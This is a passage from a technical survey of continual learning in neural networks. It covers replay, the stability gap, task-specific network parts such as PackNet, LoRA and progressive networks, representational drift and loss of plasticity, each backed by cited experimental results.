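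Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replay, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. In Llama models with 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the new kind of data was rare in pretraining. It no longer helped when the small models had already seen three-quarters of the new data during pretraining.

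### The stability gap

Most studies test a network only after it finishes each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested it after every training step and found that accuracy on earlier tasks often fell sharply at the start of a new task, then partly or fully recovered. They called this the stability gap. The prediction for *a*, which fell to 0.86 and then returned to 1, is a small example.

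In De Lange and colleagues' main experiment, a network with a replay buffer learned the 100 classes of MiniImageNet in 20 tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy that each old task had reached since the network learned it averaged only 0.5%. When they tested the network only every 1,000 steps, the average of these lowest accuracies was 3.6%, so infrequent testing missed part of the drop.

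The gap was wider when tasks differed more. On three tasks of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. The gap also appeared with EWC, SI and Learning without Forgetting.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal gradients. A network that has just finished a task fits its stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero, while the gradient of the new loss is large. In the two-weight example, the first step is the same with or without replay because the error on a is zero. Replay starts to correct the old prediction only after it has moved. EWC's penalty likewise has no gradient until the weights leave their old values. This explanation is less complete for GEM, which depends on the angle between gradients rather than their size. GEM had a larger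 gap than plain replay on split MNIST, and De Lange and colleagues did not fully explain why.

A larger buffer does not solve the problem. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, kept all the old data and trained jointly on every CIFAR-100 task seen so far, but accuracy on the first task still fell sharply whenever a new one arrived. They argue that the drop is caused by the route gradient descent takes. In the two-weight example, the straight route from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75) would keep the prediction for a at 1 throughout. Earlier studies of deep networks also found straight paths between the old solution and the joint one along which the loss on the old tasks stayed low. However, Hess and colleagues found no clear and consistent benefit from combining replay with GEM's gradient correction.

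Much of the drop in accuracy in class-incremental learning comes from the head. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) replaced the head at test time with a rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean feature. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the largest drop during a new task averaged 54% of the starting accuracy with the trained head, 24% with class means calculated from a buffer of 2,000 images, and 14% with class means calculated from all the old data. They tested the network only after each pass through the data, so they may have missed shorter drops in the quality of the features.

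The gap can also appear when the data distribution stays the same. *Chunking* (2023) found similar drops in all but one of its tests when a network moved from one portion of a dataset to the next. The paper names large early gradients as a possible cause.

In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven showed that the gap also affects agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their agents balanced a pole on a moving cart in three tasks. The tasks had the same physics, but each applied a different transformation to the four numbers describing the cart and pole. The agents kept practising every earlier task, and each update used equal amounts of experience from all tasks so far. Even so, with each of the four learning algorithms, performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then partly or fully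 recovered.

Pusch and colleagues then tested weights along straight lines between the saved solutions. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along the whole line, so there was a path that preserved it better than the one training took. For the other two, performance fell along the line as well, which rules out the straight path but not others.

Researchers have begun to modify the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that temporarily increasing the strength of the network's units after a task change makes the gaps smaller. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimizer that automatically pulls the weights back more strongly after a task change.

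People may also forget temporarily when they start to learn something new. *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), a University of Groningen news article, describes how researchers there and at KU Leuven looked for this stability gap in human learning. In his lecture, van de Ven outlines a direct test in which people learn one task, then practise it alongside a second. A stability gap would show up as a poor score on the first task early in the mixed practice, followed by a recovery.

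### Storage, computing and access to data

Replay needs space to store old examples and extra computing to train on them. Chaudhry and colleagues' method doubles the size of each batch. If replay makes up a share ρ of training, fitting the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so a 1% share adds about 1% and a 50% share doubles the total. Riemer and colleagues use three web texts per new example, which takes about four times the computing and disk space of ordinary fine-tuning. GEM also computes gradients for every old task at each step. On the rotated digits, GEM took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for naive training and 169 for EWC.

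A low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires more steps. Marek and colleagues found that replay let them use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, which shortened total training time even though each batch included old text.

Access to old data can limit replay more than cost does. Riemer and colleagues note that companies rarely publish the data behind their open models because some of it is proprietary or the work of paid annotators, and because licences and privacy concerns can prevent its release. A hospital may have to delete the scans its model learned from. Even data that an organization is allowed to keep can become outdated, and replaying it then teaches the model answers that are no longer right.

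## Can different knowledge be kept in different parts of the network?

Keeping knowledge in separate parts of the network can rule out forgetting, whereas penalties and replay only make it less likely. If training on a new task can't alter anything that the old predictions depend on, those predictions stay exactly the same. However, this approach requires the network to grow or use up its spare capacity, and it often requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

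### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, called a column. They train the first column on the first task and then freeze it. For the next task they add a column with random weights, and each of its layers receives input from the layer below in every column so far. Layer i of column k computes

h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) h(i−1, j) )

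where the sum runs over the earlier columns j. W holds the column's own weights, U holds the side connections from older columns, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Only the new column's W and U change during training.

The side connections run only from old columns to new ones. If new units also fed into an old layer, they would change its output even with the old weights frozen.

The number of columns grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. If all columns have the same width, ten tasks need roughly 55 times the weights of one column, because the network needs weights for the ten columns and for the connections between 45 pairs of columns. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used only a small part of their capacity, so pruning could remove many of these weights. Choosing the right column at test time still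 requires the task's label.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a related method that uses only two networks. The first learns the new task with the help of side connections. Further training then compresses what it learned into the second, which holds everything learned earlier. The total size stays fixed, but compression changes the second network's old weights, so this step needs its own protection against forgetting.

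### Packing several tasks into one network

Large networks usually work almost as well after losing half their weights. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, use the freed weights for new tasks:

1. Train the network on the current task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of this task's weights to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
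4. For the next task, use all the frozen weights but train only the freed ones, and return to step 2.

A mask records which weights each task uses, and the network switches off weights trained for later tasks when it handles an earlier one. The rotated two-weight example shows why this is necessary. The old input is (0.71, 0.71), and after pruning one weight and retraining the other, the weights are (1.41, 0), which correctly predict 1. Fitting the new input (−0.14, 0.99) with the free weight moves that weight from 0 to 0.20. This would raise the old prediction to 1.14 if both weights were switched on, but masking the second weight keeps it at 1.

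Mallya and Lazebnik started from a VGG network trained on ImageNet and added three tasks: recognizing kinds of birds, cars and flowers. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head on frozen features | 28.4 | 36.8 | 56.4 | 20.5 | 562 MB |
| Learning without Forgetting | 39.2 | 30.4 | 23.0 | 15.2 | 562 MB |
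| PackNet | 29.3 | 25.7 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 595 MB |
| Four separate networks | 28.4 | 22.6 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 2,173 MB |

The initial pruning raises the ImageNet error by 0.9 points, and later tasks don't change it. The new tasks do much better than when only a new head is trained, so they benefit from free weights throughout the network.

But the free weights run out as tasks are added. Of the 134 million weights below the head, 67 million are free after ImageNet. All the free weights are trained on each new task and a quarter of them are kept for it, which leaves about 50 million free after one added task, 38 million after two and fewer than 4 million after ten. The effect was visible with only three added tasks, as the error on cars was 16.0% when cars were added first, 18.3% when second and 19.9% when third. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore suggest adding the hardest or least related task first.

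### Masks and adapters

Other designs never change the original weights at all. Piggyback, a method from 2018, freezes a trained backbone and learns a mask for each task that switches individual weights on or off. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead adds a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W + (α/r) × A × B

where A and B are thin matrices with only r columns and r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and r = 8, the correction needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

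| Design | What it stores for each task, apart from the head |
|---|---|
| Progressive network | A full column and its side connections |
| PackNet | A mask, at one or two bits per weight in total for up to four tasks |
| Piggyback | A mask, at one bit per weight |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices for each adapted weight matrix |

LoRA prevents forgetting only if each task has its own adapter and the network switches that adapter off for other tasks. If a language model uses one adapter for everything, the adapter affects every input, so training it can cause forgetting.

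### Separating directions instead of weights

Two tasks can also share every weight if their updates move the weights in different directions. In a linear model, a weight change Δw leaves the prediction for an old input x unchanged whenever Δw · x = 0. Gradient projection therefore removes from each update the part that lies in the span of the old inputs, meaning all the directions that combinations of those inputs can form. If m₁, m₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover this span, the gradient g becomes

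g − Σᵢ (g · mᵢ) mᵢ

In the two-weight example, the span of the old input a = (1, 0) is the first axis. Each step on b = (0.6, 0.8) normally moves both weights, but projection removes the change to the first weight and leaves a step along (0, 0.8). Training ends at (1, −0.75), which fits both inputs. Unlike GEM, projection protects the prediction for a from the first step onward. It also works in the rotated example, where EWC failed.

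After the model has learned a and b, however, their span covers the whole plane. If a third input (0, 1) has any target other than −0.75, projection reduces every update to zero and the model can't learn it. A layer with 512 inputs has room for at most 512 independent old inputs. Fully collapsed features of a ten-class task would take up about ten directions, so the layer could hold roughly 50 such tasks, but real features take up many more directions. Learning also slows down before the room runs out. If a new input is 15 degrees from the old span, each step corrects 7% as much of the error as it would without projection.

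In a deep network, projection can work layer by layer. If no update changes any layer's response to its old inputs, each layer passes the same values to the next, and the network's output on old data stays the same. In the earlier example with one hidden feature, this rule freezes the first entry of u and the output weight v. Training then reaches the perfect solution, u = (1, 0) and v = 1.

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients from the old tasks and removes those directions from new updates. This is less reliable because the gradients change as the weights move. In the same small network, the stored gradient for a is (1, 0, 1), where the first two numbers are for the entries of u and the third is for v. Training on the new input with that direction removed leaves v at 0.71 and the first entry of u at 1.29. The prediction for a falls to 0.91, compared with zero after naive training.

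### One extra layer for blood-flow predictions

Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (2026), in *SLE-FNO*, compared these approaches on a fluid dynamics problem. Their network uses five snapshots of a substance spreading through an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, to predict the average friction of the blood against the artery wall. The network is a Fourier neural operator, which transforms a field into waves of different lengths and learns how to change the long ones.

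They trained the network on 160 simulations (task A), then on three tasks with new shapes and flow rates (B, C and D), using eight training simulations for each. Their method, single-layer extension, freezes the original network and trains an extra Fourier layer alongside it for each new task. The network adds the extra layer's output to its own features just before the frozen output stage. The extra layers for B and C each increased the number of weights by 1.5%, and the one for D increased it by 4.4%.

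The table shows results after all four tasks, with the correct task given at test time. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score | Mean forgetting | Score on task D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 0.473 | 0.542 | 0.864 |
| OGD | 0.553 | 0.429 | 0.859 |
| EWC | 0.771 | 0.114 | 0.785 |
| Replay of 18 stored simulations | 0.824 | 0.077 | 0.860 |
| Piggyback | 0.872 | 0 | 0.832 |
| LoRA, one adapter per task | 0.875 | 0 | 0.838 |
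| Single-layer extension | 0.876 | 0 | 0.830 |

All three methods with separate parts for each task beat the others, and the differences among them were smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment therefore supports separation in general more than the single extra layer. Piggyback used masks with continuous values here, so each mask was as large as the network. The extra layer did about as well with far less storage. OGD helped only a little and took about eight times as long as naive training on task B.

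The scores look better than the underlying errors because they are calculated as exp(−0.6 × relative error). A score of 0.83 on task D corresponds to a relative error of about 31%. The tests for B, C and D used only two simulations per run.

### Choosing the right part

Without a task label, the system has to infer which part to use. When tasks have different classes, as in class-incremental learning, a wrong choice always gives a wrong answer, so

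accuracy = chance of choosing the right part × accuracy of that part

Separating knowledge into different parts of the network doesn't by itself solve class-incremental learning, because the system must also choose the right part for each input. If each part is 99% accurate but the system chooses correctly only 80% of the time, overall accuracy is about 79%.

One solution is to try every part and compare the results. This takes a lot of computation with PackNet, because each task's mask changes the signals throughout the network, so each task needs its own pass. Mallya and Lazebnik also tested a version that prunes whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern) and can produce outputs for all tasks in a single pass. Pruning filters freed too few weights in the lower layers, and the error on cars was 34.8%, compared with 14.0% when they pruned individual weights.

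Elhadidy and colleagues use a separate router that stores, for each task, the main directions in which the inputs vary after a nonlinear transformation. It sends a new input to the task whose directions reconstruct it most accurately. The router chose correctly for 456 of 460 test inputs (99.1%), but 400 of those inputs came from task A. All four mistakes were among the 20 inputs from task D, where its accuracy was 80%. Routing lowered the score on D from 0.830 to 0.778 and the average over the four tasks from 0.876 to 0.863.

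The harm done by a routing mistake depends on which part of the network receives the input. The router sent the four misplaced inputs to the original network, which scores 0.513 on task D, while task C's extra layer would have scored 0.014. Averaging the predictions of all parts needs no router, but it scored only 0.240 on D.

The router can also reject inputs that resemble none of the known tasks, so that the system can add a new part. Making it strict enough to catch every unfamiliar input lowered its accuracy on familiar ones by about 7%. A router that receives only the inputs cannot work if the same input has different right answers in different tasks, as with the flat before and after the railway station opened.

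### Adding units on demand

*NORACL* (April 2026) needs no router because all tasks share one growing network. EWC protects the old weights but still lets them move, so forgetting is not exactly zero.

A layer gains units when two conditions hold. First, its existing units produce nearly as many independent patterns of activity as they did at the end of the previous task, which suggests that none are unused. Second, the Fisher information of its weights on the current task is high compared with past values, which suggests that the weights are too important to overwrite. The new units start with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding them doesn't change any predictions at first.

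The table compares the growing network with the largest fixed network that used EWC. Both had two hidden layers, and neither received task labels.

| Benchmark | Growing network | Largest fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 79.4%, 49,200 weights | 73.3%, 54,900 weights |
| Rotated MNIST, 5 tasks | 74.9%, 42,900 weights | 75.2%, 54,900 weights |
| Split MNIST, even or odd | 73.9%, 23,300 weights | 72.5%, 54,900 weights |

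Growing the network clearly improved accuracy only on permuted MNIST, but it reduced the number of weights needed on all three benchmarks. The growth also occurred in sensible places. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels, which requires new early features, and its first layer grew from about 32 to 60 units while the second hardly changed. On split MNIST, where all tasks contain ordinary digits, the second layer grew faster.

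On CIFAR-10, with features from a frozen pretrained network, the trainable layers grew by about 28%, from 82,200 weights to 105,000. Accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 85.4% for a fixed network of similar size, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Over 50 permuted tasks, the growing network beat a network fixed at the same final size from the start, but its average accuracy was still only about 48%.

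New units take time to become useful. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) added units to the head of an image classifier during training on CIFAR-100. The new units soon became about as active as the old ones but received much weaker gradients. Growth worked best when the new units had enough time to train before the data changed again. Starting units with zero outgoing weights also causes a delay. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights passes through its outgoing weights, so the incoming weights can't start learning until the outgoing ones have moved away from zero.

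### Updating a few memory slots

In a language model, a new fact should need only a small part of the network. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with a memory layer, which works like a large table with a million slots, each holding a key and a value. This memory replaced one ordinary layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights, and its values alone contain about a billion numbers. For each token, the layer compares four queries with the keys. For each query, it reads and combines the values of only the 32 best-matching slots.

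Training only the slots that the new text reads still caused forgetting, because some of those slots help with general skills such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i by how specific it is to the new text:

score = (reads of slot i / all reads in the batch) × log[(B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1)]

B is the number of background batches of general text, here 1,000, and Bᵢ is the number of those that read the slot. A slot that every background batch reads scores zero, however often the new text uses it. Each training step changes only the values of the top-scoring slots.

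The keys stay frozen too, so the lookup selects the same slots for an old input as before, and the prediction changes only if one of those slots has changed. The lookup therefore routes each token without task labels. Some forgetting remains because old and new text can use the same slots.

Lin and colleagues taught the memory model 1,000 facts, updating 500 slots per step. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and by 71% when they trained a single LoRA adapter. They trained the memory model with plain gradient descent because it reduced forgetting further, but used a different optimizer for the ordinary models. Plain gradient descent made the ordinary models forget less but also learn less. The memory model still had the advantage when all the methods used the ordinary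 models' optimizer.

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable trade-off when they added memory to a finished model. They put memory layers alongside three existing layers of a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion weights, making the model about 10.5% larger. They first trained the new layers on general assistant replies, then taught the model to answer medical exam questions with four options.

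| Method | Medical exam | General trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Training all weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory caused almost no forgetting, but it raised the exam score only about half as much as LoRA did. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal exam scores, so some of the benefit may come from learning less. Lin and colleagues varied how much each method learned, and sparse memory forgot less at similar levels of learning. Their model had used its memory throughout pretraining, which may explain part of the difference. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the existing layers instead of adding to them, trivia accuracy fell to about 18–21% and the exam score rose by only one point.

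### What separation gives up

Freezing part of a network keeps it from getting worse, but also keeps later data from improving it, whereas joint training lets every task refine the shared features. EWC leaves some room for improvement. In Elhadidy and colleagues' experiment, its scores rose slightly during training on task D, from 0.736 to 0.756 on task A and from 0.763 to 0.794 on task B. The gain on B is within the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

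New tasks can still use old knowledge if the design gives them access to it. In single-layer extension, every extra layer builds only on the network from task A, so nothing learned on B can help with C. Progressive networks connect each column to all earlier ones. Rusu and colleagues measured the benefit as average performance during training, expressed as a percentage of a new network's. On Atari games, two-column networks had a median score of 112, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 110. In 3D mazes, the median was 115 for two-column networks and 112 for fine-tuning, but the means were 491 and 235 because a few tasks benefited far more than the rest. Progressive networks kept the old skills and gained at least as much from them on new tasks as fine-tuning did.

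But access to old features can make a new task harder to learn. Rusu and colleagues found that it slowed learning, compared with training from scratch, in two of the 12 Atari games. The worst cases occurred when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and developed none of its own. The researchers suggest that the old features were good enough for a mediocre strategy, which the agent then failed to improve.

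Partial protection has a similar drawback in a large medical model. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct brain scans, then extended it to ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and tumours. After each stage, they froze the modules that mattered most and left the rest trainable. Forgetting, measured as lost image fidelity, peaked at 0.03 decibels, compared with 5.93 for naive training and 10.20 for EWC. But on structural similarity, the measure the model was trained to improve, the protected model averaged 0.810, slightly below naive training at 0.829. The gap widened when the input format also changed between pretraining and the later stages, with the protected model at 0.616 and naive training at 0.802.

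## Does preventing drift also prevent new learning?

EWC and freezing parts of a network protect old knowledge by limiting how much the network can change, but it has to change to learn. How much these methods hinder new learning depends on whether it requires old features to move.

### Drift without forgetting

Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" more narrowly than geometric drift. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) define it as a change in how a task is represented without a change in performance on that task. The change must also accumulate over time, which rules out passing noise such as lapses of attention. If performance also rises or falls, they call the change learning or forgetting.

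The small network with one hidden feature shows the difference. It predicts v × (u · x). With u = (1, 0) and v = 1, the feature and the prediction for the old input a = (1, 0) are both 1. If u grows to (2, 0) while v shrinks to 0.5, the feature doubles but every prediction stays the same, which is representational drift. If u grows to (2, 0) while v stays at 1, the feature also doubles, but the prediction for a becomes 2, which is wrong.

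Recordings that follow the same neurons for weeks or months show drift in rodents, nonhuman primates, songbirds, zebrafish and people. Individual neurons gradually change what they respond to, but the information in a large population often stays readable. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and slower in areas that handle early sensory processing or movement. It isn't universal, since bats that fly fixed routes keep very stable maps of space. How new learning affects drift is unclear. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite one study in which further tasks sped up drift in artificial networks and another in which new environments slowed it in mice.

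Some researchers argue that penalizing weight changes or giving each task its own part of the network limits drift, while replay and penalizing changes in outputs allow it. With replay, later layers can adjust as the features they receive change. These researchers see drift as a by-product of learning while maintaining old skills, and do not think drift itself protects memory.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Drift to Remember*, take the opposite view. Their system, DriftNet, uses noise to keep the weights moving, saves copies along the way, and groups the copies by task. At test time it uses the group whose copies agree most closely. On class-incremental CIFAR-10 it reached 80.2%, against 19.2% for a network that kept only its most recent copies and 84.3% for joint training. But the saved copies can't forget, so these results don't show that drift protects knowledge within a single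 set of weights. DriftNet is a form of separation in which drift helps to choose the right group. In a simulation with two linear tasks, more noise raised the share of tests in which it chose correctly from 50% to 94%. On CIFAR-10, that share was at least 97.6% even without noise added to the gradients.

### What happens when old features are held still

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, by Yikai Si and Shanshan Qin, compares how much drift different remedies allow. For each condition, they trained ten ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, split into 20 tasks of five classes each. The networks were given the task identity at test time. After each task, they recorded each network's features for the same held-out images from the first task.

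With naive training, the network learned each new task but quickly forgot the earlier ones. EWC kept the features almost still, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting fell between these two methods, with moderate drift. Replay with 300 stored images per class gave the best retention, and the network kept learning new tasks while its features for the first task's images moved steadily further from where they had started.

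Much of this movement preserved the relations between images. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was still between 0.68 and 0.80 after 19 further tasks. In the first stage, however, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring tasks and varied widely between networks, so CKA can also be low in layers far from the output.

Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and feeds its state from each step into the next. It had 256 hidden units and learned 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition, such as responding towards a stimulus or away from it. With naive training, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay of 300 trials per task, accuracy almost always stayed at 0.95 or above. It fell below that only briefly, for example on responding towards a stimulus when the network had just learned to respond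 away from it.

Yet over whole trials of the same task, the correlation between the network's activity at the two most distant points in training fell to 0.59. The units' average activity was better preserved (a correlation of about 0.63) than the timing of each unit's activity (about 0.43). A recurrent network can therefore perform an old task almost perfectly even after its internal code has changed considerably.

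To test whether suppressing drift impairs learning, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay that kept the features of the first task's images close to their original values in the ResNet's last two stages. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but lowered the accuracy the network reached on each new task. A similar penalty had reduced forgetting in Kazanskii's experiments on split MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the network still forgot a lot despite replay from a small store. In Si and Qin's experiment, replay had already preserved accuracy on the first task, so the penalty brought little benefit to offset the lower accuracy on new tasks.

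Part of the reduction in new learning may come from penalizing harmless movement. The penalty measures how far each image's features have moved, so it resists a rotation of all the features as strongly as a change that mixes up the classes. Si and Qin acknowledge that another way of anchoring features might restrict learning less, and that the penalty may restrict learning for reasons unrelated to drift. The experiment's results would fit if drift helps a network learn, but also if drift merely accompanies the weight changes that learning requires.

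The comparison between methods is weaker evidence than the anchoring test. Si and Qin did not match the methods for old-task accuracy, new-task accuracy or total weight change. They also used a very strong EWC penalty, so EWC's poor learning in this test is little evidence of how it would learn at a moderate strength. In the recurrent network, EWC and Learning without Forgetting worked too unreliably for their drift to be compared. All the networks learned the tasks in the same order, and the results may not extend to class-incremental learning.

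A network can learn new tasks without letting its old features move. Progressive networks and PackNet did this with their old weights frozen, because each task had new or spare weights to use. Preventing drift interferes with new learning mainly when old and new tasks must share units.

### When a network stops learning

A network whose weights are free to move can also gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks after long training, often on changing data. This is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long sequence of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each task, the network received a new head and made 250 passes through 1,200 small training images.

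On early tasks, the network reached up to 88% accuracy on new images. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was near or below that of a linear classifier, depending on the learning rate. Forgetting can't explain this decline directly, because each test covered only the task the network had just learned.

In a second experiment, a network kept training as CIFAR-100 classes were added five at a time, with all the old training data retained. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Retaining all the old data therefore prevents the usual cause of forgetting but not the loss of plasticity.

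In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. The standard learning algorithm did well until the first change, then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. Dohare and colleagues point out that both failures occurred here, since the robot forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

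### Inactive units, low rank and large weights

Dohare and colleagues found three changes in networks that had lost plasticity. First, many units had become inactive. A common type of unit outputs max(0, u · x), so with u = (−1, −1) it outputs zero for every input with positive entries. Its gradient is then also zero, so training on such inputs cannot reactivate it. In a sequence of 800 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels, up to 25% of the units became inactive at one learning rate.

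Second, the features had a lower effective rank, which measures how many directions they use. If pᵢ is each direction's share of the total strength (its singular value divided by the sum of them all), then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2. A network that starts a new task with features this concentrated has few distinct patterns to build on.

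Third, the weights had grown. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate low enough to be safe in the steep directions then makes progress very slow in the flat ones.

These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse, even though none of the three measures was much worse than in ordinary training. The Adam optimizer and a form of normalization also increased the loss of plasticity, while penalizing large weights reduced it. Combining that penalty with small random changes to the weights worked even better on the shuffled digits, but only within a narrow range of settings.

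### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, adds fresh random units throughout training. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × Σ |outgoing weights|

The algorithm periodically replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that adding it doesn't change the network's predictions. Its score also starts at zero, so it is exempt from replacement for a set number of steps. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 steps.

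This eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and kept accuracy high over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the last task, the network reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. A network starting from scratch needed about 125, so earlier learning was still helping. The walking robot also kept its ability to adapt when the algorithm was combined with a small penalty on large weights.

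But the score depends only on current data. A unit that responds to zeros and ones may be inactive while the network trains on twos and threes, so the algorithm could replace it. Dohare and colleagues state that the method does not address forgetting, and suggest a score that also accounts for which units were useful in the past. Van der Veldt and colleagues hypothesize that combining such a method with replay could preserve both old skills and the ability to learn, with drifting features as a side effect.

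### Plasticity in language models

Larger models lose plasticity later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained Transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

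All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, but the model with 83 million weights began only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. Before declining, the larger models benefited from the other languages, and the largest improved its score by more than 1.5%. Doubling the number of weights less than doubled the time before a model began to decline.

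The decline also appeared when the models trained on a constant mixture of languages, so it doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found growing weights, inactive units and malfunctioning attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that combine information from different tokens), but no single cause. Their score averages the loss over all of the Vietnamese training, including the loss at the start, so some of the decline could come from forgetting features that were useful for Vietnamese rather than from slower learning.

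*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a common mechanism for loss of plasticity, based on the Hessian, the matrix that describes the loss function's curvature in each direction the weights can change. In a network that has lost plasticity, most of this curvature has disappeared by the start of a new task, which leaves gradient descent with few useful directions. Existing remedies aimed at seemingly different causes all prevented this collapse, and a new penalty designed to prevent it directly did at least as well. According to the paper, however, researchers have not agreed on what drives loss of plasticity.

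### Does feature collapse link the two failures?

If a network runs out of independent directions for new features, it may have to overwrite old ones. Loss of plasticity would then cause forgetting. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, tested this idea by tracking effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions are in use, in four kinds of network under naive training, Learning without Forgetting and replay. In a simple network trained naively on split MNIST, the effective rank of the features fell from about 45 after the second task to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting increased. They conclude that the collapse of effective rank drives forgetting.

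Their results on CIFAR-100, in 20 tasks of five classes, fit this conclusion less well. The table shows a ResNet-18.

| Training | Rank of features | Rank of early weights | Late average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Collapsed | Fell continuously | About 20% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Stayed higher | Fell the most | Nearly 60% |
| Replay | Stayed highest | Fell more slowly | Nearly 80% |

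Feature rank follows accuracy, but the rank of the early weights does not. Learning without Forgetting had the worst collapse in those weights, yet it retained far more than naive training. Feature rank also has exceptions. On split MNIST, a recurrent network had low feature rank with all three methods but forgot almost nothing with replay. The simple network began to forget during the second task, before its feature rank collapsed.

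The number of classes in training could explain much of the link between feature rank and forgetting. Neural collapse would leave only about four dimensions in use after naive training on five classes, but more after replay of many classes. Replay would then raise the rank and reduce forgetting without either effect causing the other. The accuracies also give some reason to doubt that the setting is class-incremental, as Zhu and Jin describe it. A network that recognized only the latest five of 100 classes would average about 5%, whereas guessing among five classes would give 20%.

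Zhu and Jin did not measure how well the networks learned each new task, so their experiment can't show whether loss of plasticity leads to forgetting. Other results show that each can occur without the other. Si and Qin's naively trained ResNet kept learning new tasks while it forgot old ones, and Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity while training on all its old data.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

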